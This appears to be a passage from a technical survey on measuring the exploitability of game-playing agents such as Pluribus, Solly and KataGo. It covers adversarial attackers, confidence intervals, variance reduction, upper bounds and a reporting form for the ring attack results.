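In 2019, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm introduced Pluribus, which beat human professionals at no-limit hold'em with more than two players. They judged it by its results against people. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues point this out in *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) when explaining why they evaluated their own agent the same way. They add that an equilibrium is hard to find with three or more players, and that playing one might not win anyway because the opponents may not be playing their part of it.

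The size of the game also prevents exact measurement. In hold'em, a single opponent can have any of 1,225 hands, but two opponents can have 1,225 × 1,128, or about 1.4 million, combinations of hands, and five can have about 1.2 × 10¹⁵. The efficient methods that made exact measurement possible in two-player limit hold'em rely on a short list of the opponent's possible hands, and with more opponents the list of combinations is no longer short.

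Even a NashConv of zero would not have shown that Pluribus was safe against a table of opponents. A match at least directly tests whether the program beats strong players.

Researchers could still put a lower bound on how much one player could gain against five copies of Pluribus. They could build an attacker that samples the opponents' possible hands instead of listing every combination, have it play real hands against the five copies, and use its winnings as the bound.

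Poker also avoids some of the difficulty of having many players. Anthony and colleagues note that players often fold early until only two remain, and that the rules forbid collusion. A program for six-player poker therefore makes many of its important decisions in what is effectively a two-player game, so its success is weaker evidence about games in which everyone stays involved.

### Liar's Poker

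Dewey and colleagues chose Liar's Poker because nobody can fold. Each player gets a private set of digits. The players take turns bidding on how many times a digit appears across all hands, and each can either raise the last bid or challenge it. If everyone else challenges a bid, the bidder may raise it once. If the bidder doesn't, the players count the digits. The bidder wins 1 from each opponent if the bid was right and loses 1 to each if it was wrong.

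Their agent, Solly, learned by self-play. In the three-player version, each hand had three digits, from 1 to 3. To measure exploitability, the team froze two copies of Solly and trained an attacker in the remaining seat, with a separate attacker for each of the three positions. The attackers were deep Q-networks, which learn to predict the future reward of each action and choose the action with the highest prediction. The team trained each one for 1 million steps, tested each one for 1,000 rounds after every 5,000 steps, and averaged the results of the last ten tests.

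The attackers won about 1.0 per round against a version of Solly from 10,000 steps into its training, and about 0.25 against later versions, with each of the two later copies losing about 0.125. The most they could have won was 2 per round, by making a successful final bid every time. Because the game is zero-sum, NashConv is three times the average that a best response would win per seat, so it is at least about 0.75 for the later versions. The attackers did about equally well in all three seats, so the weakness isn't limited to one of them.

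In the two-player version with the same hands, an attacker won 0.12 ± 0.03 per round out of a possible 1. This is about the same share of the maximum as in the three-player game, though both figures are lower bounds.

Dewey and colleagues also tried an attacker with hidden layers four times as large. It did no better, so they conclude that network size wasn't limiting the attackers. But the larger attacker used the same learning algorithm, so it could have missed the same opportunities. The fall from 1.0 to 0.25 is large enough that the later versions are probably much less exploitable, but the remaining 0.25 is weak evidence of how close they are to an equilibrium.

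The match against people gave a far less precise estimate. Solly won an average of 0.17 per hand over 100 three-player hands against two former Wall Street players, with a standard error of 0.15. This result is consistent with Solly being better, equal or slightly worse. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 900 hands.

In another test, Solly played against two copies of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. One copy won 15 units per 100 rounds, the other lost 12, and Solly lost 3. In the two-player game, Solly had beaten o3 by 9 units per 100 rounds. Dewey and colleagues suspect a subtle form of collusion, in which each copy's bids reveal its hand to the other because the models rarely bluff and both copies reason in the same way.

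The results don't look much like a successful coalition, though. Four fifths of the winning copy's profit came from the other copy, and together the two won only 3 units per 100 rounds from Solly. That could easily be luck, if the results varied as much as they did against the human players. The test shows that agents can help one another without any agreement, just by being alike. To measure how much Solly could lose to a real coalition, the team would have to train two attackers together and reward them for Solly's losses.

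### Populations of thousands

For games with thousands of players, researchers often use a mean-field model, in which each agent responds to the overall distribution of the others instead of to each one separately. Li, Wang and Jin (2026), in *Mean-Field Diffuser*, train one policy for populations of up to 10,000 identical agents, and define exploitability as what a single agent could gain by switching to another policy while the others keep theirs.

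Their protocol fixes all agents but one and trains three attackers for the remaining place. The first uses REINFORCE (a basic policy-gradient algorithm), the second uses PPO, and the third looks one step ahead and picks the action with the highest estimated value. Training uses 50,000 simulated runs. The team then averages each attacker's reward over 1,000 episodes, takes the highest of the three averages, and subtracts what an agent earns by following the common policy.

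Using three different algorithms is a useful precaution in case one gets stuck. PPO and the one-step attacker reached at least 97% of REINFORCE's result in two of the test games and 94% in the third. The paper at one point describes the bound as tight, but agreement among three attackers doesn't establish this, because all three could miss the same long-term plan.

For 10,000 agents, the paper reports an exploitability below 0.02 in two games and below 0.05 in the third, called Battle. These figures are fractions of

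r_max × H / (1 − γ)

where r_max is the largest possible reward in one step, H is the number of steps planned ahead, and γ is the discount, which makes later rewards count for less. This scale makes the figures look smaller than they are. A discounted total can't exceed r_max / (1 − γ), so no change of policy can gain more than twice that amount, and the reported fraction can't exceed 2/H. In Battle, H is 100, so the highest possible value is 0.02. Yet the paper mentions residual values of up to 0.038, which must come from Battle because the other two games are below 0.02. The experiments therefore seem to use a different scale from the printed formula. The figures may still be useful for comparing methods within the paper, but not for judging how much an attacker could gain.

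The paper also measures different things in the three games. In the Ising model, each agent chooses one of two states and earns more by matching its neighbours, so the test measures an individual's gain. In Battle, a fight between two teams, the paper measures how much a whole team could gain by changing its policy while the other team keeps its own, which is much closer to ordinary two-player exploitability.

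In the third game, Gaussian Squeeze, all the agents receive the same reward, which depends on their combined actions, so an attacker that increases its own reward increases everyone's and exploits nobody. A low exploitability score also doesn't show that the agents coordinate well. Suppose 10,000 agents should each contribute 1, the most any of them can give, but they all contribute 0.5. An agent that doubles its contribution closes only one ten-thousandth of the gap, so it gains almost nothing by changing alone, even though the population reaches only half its target. For a game like this, the shared reward is a better measure of the policy, and an attacker trained to reduce that reward would show how much damage one faulty or hostile agent could do.

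## Checking the number and reporting it

An attacker's average score over a limited number of games is only an estimate of its expected winnings. The estimate can be too high because of luck in the test games, or because the investigator tested several attackers and reported the best score. If the attacker loses, the investigator has to work out whether the victim is robust or the attack was poor.

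### Exact intervals for win rates

Suppose an attacker wins k of n independent games. The exact 95% interval for its true win rate, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, runs from p₁ to p₂, where

P(k or more wins, if the true rate is p₁) = 0.025

P(k or fewer wins, if the true rate is p₂) = 0.025

With no wins in 50 games, the lower end is 0 and the second equation becomes

(1 − p₂)⁵⁰ = 0.025, so p₂ = 1 − 0.025^(1/50) ≈ 7.1%

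An attacker that loses 50 games in a row may still have a true win rate of 7%. The usual textbook formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), wrongly gives a margin of zero here.

The original ring attacker lost all 50 games against the May 2023 KataGo network when the network searched 32 positions per move. With 11 positions per move, according to Wang and colleagues, the same network lost 119 of 2,050 games, or 5.8%. An attacker with a 5.8% win rate would lose 50 games in a row about 5% of the time, so the two results are only weak evidence that the extra search helped. Ruling out a win rate of 1% would take 368 straight losses.

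The 7% also applies only to that one attacker and isn't an upper bound on the victim's exploitability. Further training raised the attacker's win rate to 47%, even when the victim used a much longer search.

The ring attacker won 36 of 50 games against KataGo with 10 million visits, which gives an exact interval of 57.5% to 83.8%. The attacker almost certainly wins more than half its games. Against KataGo with 1 million visits, it won 41 of 50, which gives 68.6% to 91.4%. If the true win rates were equal, a gap of five or more wins would appear over a quarter of the time, so these results don't show that the tenfold increase in search helped KataGo.

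A perfect record can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues based an estimate of KataGo's strength on ELF OpenGo's 20 wins in 20 games against four professionals. They assumed that ELF OpenGo would beat the strongest human at least 90% of the time, but acknowledged that the record alone supports only 83%.

All these intervals assume the games are independent. If both programs play almost deterministically, many of the 50 games may be nearly identical, which would make the true uncertainty larger. An investigator can check for repeated games and vary the openings if there are many.

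### Duplicate hands and AIVAT

Poker results vary far more than win rates, because a single all-in hand can outweigh hundreds of small pots. In a duplicate match, the players play each deal twice and swap seats and cards the second time, so a player who gets a lucky hand later plays against it.

Let σ² be the variance of one hand's result and ρ the correlation between a player's two results from the same deal. The average of the two has variance

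σ²(1 + ρ) / 2

compared with σ²/2 for two unrelated hands. Good cards for one player are usually bad for the other, so ρ is negative, and the match needs only 1 + ρ times as many hands for the same margin of error.

Duplicate hands reduce the variance more when the two players play similarly. In the matches between Cepheus and older limit programs, they cut the standard deviation from about 5,000 mbb to 1,900, so about a seventh as many hands were needed for the same precision. When Lisý and Bowling ran local best response (LBR) on duplicate hands and also averaged over the victim's possible cards, the margins of error shrank by only a fifth, so they needed about 64% as many hands. The luck probably cancels less because LBR plays the same cards very differently from its victim.

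The investigator should calculate the margin of error from the total for each pair of playings, since the two results for a deal aren't independent. The players also mustn't remember the first playing of a deal. This is easy to arrange for programs, but a human match needs two people on each side.

AIVAT, the correction that the DeepStack team used, needs no second playing. It starts from an estimate v of what each situation is worth and adjusts the result of each hand:

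corrected result = result − Σ [v(what happened) − average of v over what could have happened]

AIVAT makes a correction for every deal and every random choice by a player whose policy is known. Suppose the last card helps a player with probability 1/4, and the estimated value v is +12 if it does and −4 if it doesn't. The average of v is 0, so the correction is to subtract v from the result. If the card helps and the player wins 14, the AIVAT score is 14 − 12 = 2. If it doesn't and the player loses 5, the score is −5 + 4 = −1. The corrections average zero even if v is a poor estimate, provided the investigator fixes v before seeing the results.

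In *DeepStack*, the AIVAT correction changed the program's average winnings from professionals only slightly, from 492 to 486 mbb per hand, but moved the result from just over 4 standard errors above zero to more than 20. With AIVAT, DeepStack's wins were statistically significant against ten of the eleven players who completed 3,000 hands. At the thirtyfold reduction in hands seen in the full match, a margin of ±50 mbb would take about 29,000 hands instead of 870,000. The paper's 85% reduction in standard deviation would mean a 44-fold reduction in hands.

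Someone measuring exploitability usually knows both the attacker's and the victim's policies, so AIVAT can remove the luck in both players' choices. However, an estimate v trained on sensible play may be inaccurate in the odd situations an attacker creates.

### Choosing among attackers

Suppose an investigator trains ten attackers, each with a true win rate of 50%, and tests each on 100 games. Each score has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true rate:

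50 + 1.54 × 5 ≈ 58%

The highest-scoring attacker therefore appears to beat the victim, though none of the ten actually does. An ordinary 95% interval doesn't fully protect against this error, because it excludes 50% when an attacker wins 61 or more games, and there is a 16% chance that at least one of the ten will score that high.

To avoid this problem, the investigator can use the first games only to choose an attacker, then score it on fresh games. If playing fresh games is impractical, the investigator can use a 99.5% interval for each attacker, which makes all ten intervals correct together at least 95% of the time. The same problem arises when choosing between saved versions of one attacker, lists of bet sizes or search depths. It also arises when an investigator keeps adding games until the result looks convincing, so the number of games should be set in advance.

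Wang and colleagues largely avoided this bias in their main results. They compared saved versions of the ring attacker using 50 games each, then played the strongest one for at least 1,000 games per setting against victims with no search and with 4,096 visits. Even if those totals include the original 50 games, choosing a version that got lucky in them could have inflated the results only slightly. The tests against victims with 1 million and 10 million visits used only 50 games each.

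Keeping the best of several seeds is still the right way to choose an attacker for a lower bound. Exploitability is defined by the best possible opponent, so a weak attacker's low score doesn't rule out a stronger attacker. Averaging the scores of all ten seeds would give a looser bound, and would measure how well the training method typically does.

*NashDreamer* keeps a different attacker for each seat, which is also legitimate because a best responder can use a different policy in each seat. It plays 100,000 test games per attacker, with payoffs between −1 and 1, so luck in picking the highest-scoring of ten attackers adds at most about 0.005 to the estimate for each seat, or 0.01 to the sum.

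Comparisons between victims need the same number of attacker seeds for each, since the best of twenty attackers will tend to outscore the best of five. What an interval covers also matters. The NashDreamer intervals show how much ten victims trained by the same method differed, not how much the result for one victim would change with another ten attackers.

### Finding out why an attack failed

An attack that wins nothing has at least five possible explanations, and more than one may apply.

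| Explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker is weak or has a bug | Run the same code on a solved game and on a victim with a known flaw | It misses much of the exact value, or doesn't find the flaw |
| The budget was too short | Continue training, or repeat with several times the compute | The score rises |
| The attacker had the wrong actions | Add bet sizes, change the rounds or search depth, and try scripted attacks | A different setting wins |
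| The attacker had no learning signal | Count its wins during training, then start again against a weakened victim | It had almost no wins at first, but learns in stages |
| The victim is robust | Look for an upper bound on its exploitability | The upper bound is low |

The first check is the most useful because the investigator knows the right answer. In a small poker game, for example, the investigator can make a near-equilibrium policy fold to every bet in the last round and calculate exactly how much this mistake can lose. The investigator then trains the attacker against the altered policy and sees how much of that amount the attacker wins. Repeating the test with smaller mistakes, such as folding too often with only one hand, shows roughly how small a flaw the method can find with a given budget.

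In large games, a known flaw in an agent can sometimes serve the same purpose. The unpatched KataGo network passes too early, and Wang and colleagues needed only 20.4 GPU-days to train an attacker that exploited this. If a new attack program can't rediscover the flaw with a similar budget, its failure against a stronger network is little evidence that the network is robust. Rediscovering the flaw is less informative, because a program that does so may still miss the ring attack, which requires long preparation and took about 100 times as much compute to find.

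Scripted attacks take almost no compute. Wang and colleagues tried several against KataGo, and one they call Edge won almost half its games as white against the unpatched network. None worked well against the patched network, which suggests the patch removed the simplest weaknesses.

An attacker can improve before it starts winning. Wang and colleagues also recorded the average point difference at the end of each game, although they didn't train the attacker to improve it. If an attacker's losses shrink from 100 points to 20, it is learning, and a longer run may be worthwhile. If neither the wins nor the margin change, starting with a weaker opponent is a better use of the compute. The failed chess attack described earlier probably needed a weaker starting opponent.

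Robustness is the hardest of the five explanations to confirm, because it predicts that no attack will work, and a list of failed attacks can't establish that. Each of the other four predicts that some change to the attack will help, which an investigator can test. If all the other checks come out well, the investigator can conclude only that a method able to find flaws of a certain size, with a certain budget, found none.

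### What can give an upper bound

An exact best response gives the exploitability itself, so it is both an upper and a lower bound. Where the victim came from regret minimization, the training record can also supply an upper bound. Let R₁ and R₂ be how much more each player would have earned over T iterations with the best single policy in hindsight. For the players' average policies in a two-player zero-sum game,

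NashConv = (R₁ + R₂) / T

This holds because the best single policy against a series of opponents is a best response to their average. If the two players' regrets after 1,000 iterations are 30 and 20, NashConv is 0.05 and exploitability is 0.025. Counterfactual regret minimization stores regrets for each information set, and the sum of the positive regrets is an upper limit on the player's total regret, so the bound can be computed without a separate best response.

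The regrets must cover every legal action in the full game, without sampling error, and the agent must play the average policy. Regrets computed in an abstraction don't cover the full game, which is why some limit hold'em programs became more exploitable while their regret in the smaller game was falling. An agent whose neural network only approximates the average policy doesn't meet the last condition.

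A proof that an algorithm converges to an equilibrium doesn't give an upper bound on the exploitability of an agent trained with it. The NashDreamer paper proves convergence for a version with a perfect, fixed model of the game and exact updates, but acknowledges that the practical algorithm only approximates each of these assumptions. The proof therefore gives no bound on how exploitable the trained agents are.

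*Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) derives upper bounds for games whose payoffs come from a slow simulator. The defender and attacker each have a finite pool of trained policies, arranged in a payoff table with the defender's as rows and the attacker's as columns. Filling one cell takes many simulator runs, so the method simulates some cells and predicts the rest. It then computes an equilibrium of the estimated table, in which the defender mixes its policies with probabilities p and the attacker with probabilities q.

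The standard result is that neither player can gain more than twice the largest error in the table by switching policy. Lanier and colleagues replace the largest error with a weighted one. If Δᵢⱼ is the error in the defender's payoff for row i and column j, the defender can gain at most

2 × maxᵢ Σⱼ qⱼ |Δᵢⱼ|

plus any error in solving the estimated game. A bad prediction in a column that the attacker never plays has no effect. This bound still requires the true payoffs, so they also give one that an investigator can calculate from simulated cells alone, by assuming that every unsimulated cell has the highest possible payoff.

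Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1 and the attacker plays each of two policies half the time. The defender's current policy earns 0.6 and 0.4 against them, an average of 0.5. An alternative earns 0.5 against the first, and nobody has simulated it against the second. Counting the missing payoff as 1, the maximum, gives the alternative an average of 0.75, so the defender could gain at most 0.25 by switching to it. If a simulation then gives 0.3 for that payoff, the average falls to 0.4 and switching gains nothing.

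Because simulations are noisy, the bound includes an extra term of 2ζ, where

ζ = σ × √(2 × [log(4n₁n₂/δ) + log log₂(2m)] / m)

Here σ is the size of the noise, m is the number of runs per cell, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the pools, and 1 − δ is the confidence level. The term allows for a method that decides which cells to simulate as results come in.

The 2ζ term can also be very large. In the paper's synthetic games, σ is 0.1, m is 4 and each pool has 21 policies. At 95% confidence, 2ζ is about 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the method achieved an exploitability of 0.02 to 0.08. Reducing 2ζ to 0.05 would take about 400 runs per cell. Lanier and colleagues report that their bounds are four to six times tighter than the standard one. They write in their conclusion that the bounds don't require the true payoffs, but they explain in their results section that the bounds used in this comparison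 do.

The calculable bound assumes independent noise with thin tails, a known maximum payoff, and simulated payoffs for every pair of policies that the equilibrium uses. Its most important limit is that it covers a switch to any policy in the finite pool, but not to a newly trained attacker outside it. KataGo could have had a low upper bound against a pool of ordinary Go programs and still lost to the ring attacker.

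### A reporting form

The form below lists what a reader needs to interpret or repeat a measurement, filled in for the ring attacker's games against KataGo with 10 million visits. "Not given" means that the information is missing from both the results section of the paper by Wang and colleagues and its appendices on settings and compute.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Victim version | KataGo network b40c256-s11840935168, held fixed, without the patch against early passing |
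| Victim's play-time search | 10 million visits per move, 1,024 threads |
| Rules | Modified Tromp-Taylor, with 6.5 points added to white's score |
| Access | Grey-box, plus published earlier checkpoints |
| Attacker's actions | Any legal move or a pass |
| Attacker's training compute | 2,223.2 V100 GPU-days, 14.0% of the victim's estimated total |
| Attacker's play-time compute | 600 visits per move, using the victim's network to predict replies |
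| Compute used for the test games | Not given |
| Training seeds, including failed runs | Not given |
| How the attacker was chosen | Strongest saved version, judged mainly against victims with less search |
| Test games | 50; split between black and white not given |
| Result | 36 wins (72%) |
| 95% interval | Not given; 57.5% to 83.8% by the exact method |
| Non-transitivity check | Passed: KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker |
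| Type of bound | Lower bound on exploitability |

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the attacker earns 0.44 per game on average, or 0.15 at the lower end of the interval. These figures are bounds on exploitability if the players had each colour equally often, because the value of the game is then zero. An uneven split would change how much of the attacker's score counts as exploitation, because the half point in the scoring rules out draws and the same colour therefore always wins under perfect play.

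Anyone can calculate the missing interval from the number of wins, but only the researchers can supply the colour split and the number of training runs. Not knowing the number of runs doesn't weaken the lower bound, since one successful attacker is enough, but it matters for the compute figure because a reader can't tell whether another run with the same budget would have found the ring attack.
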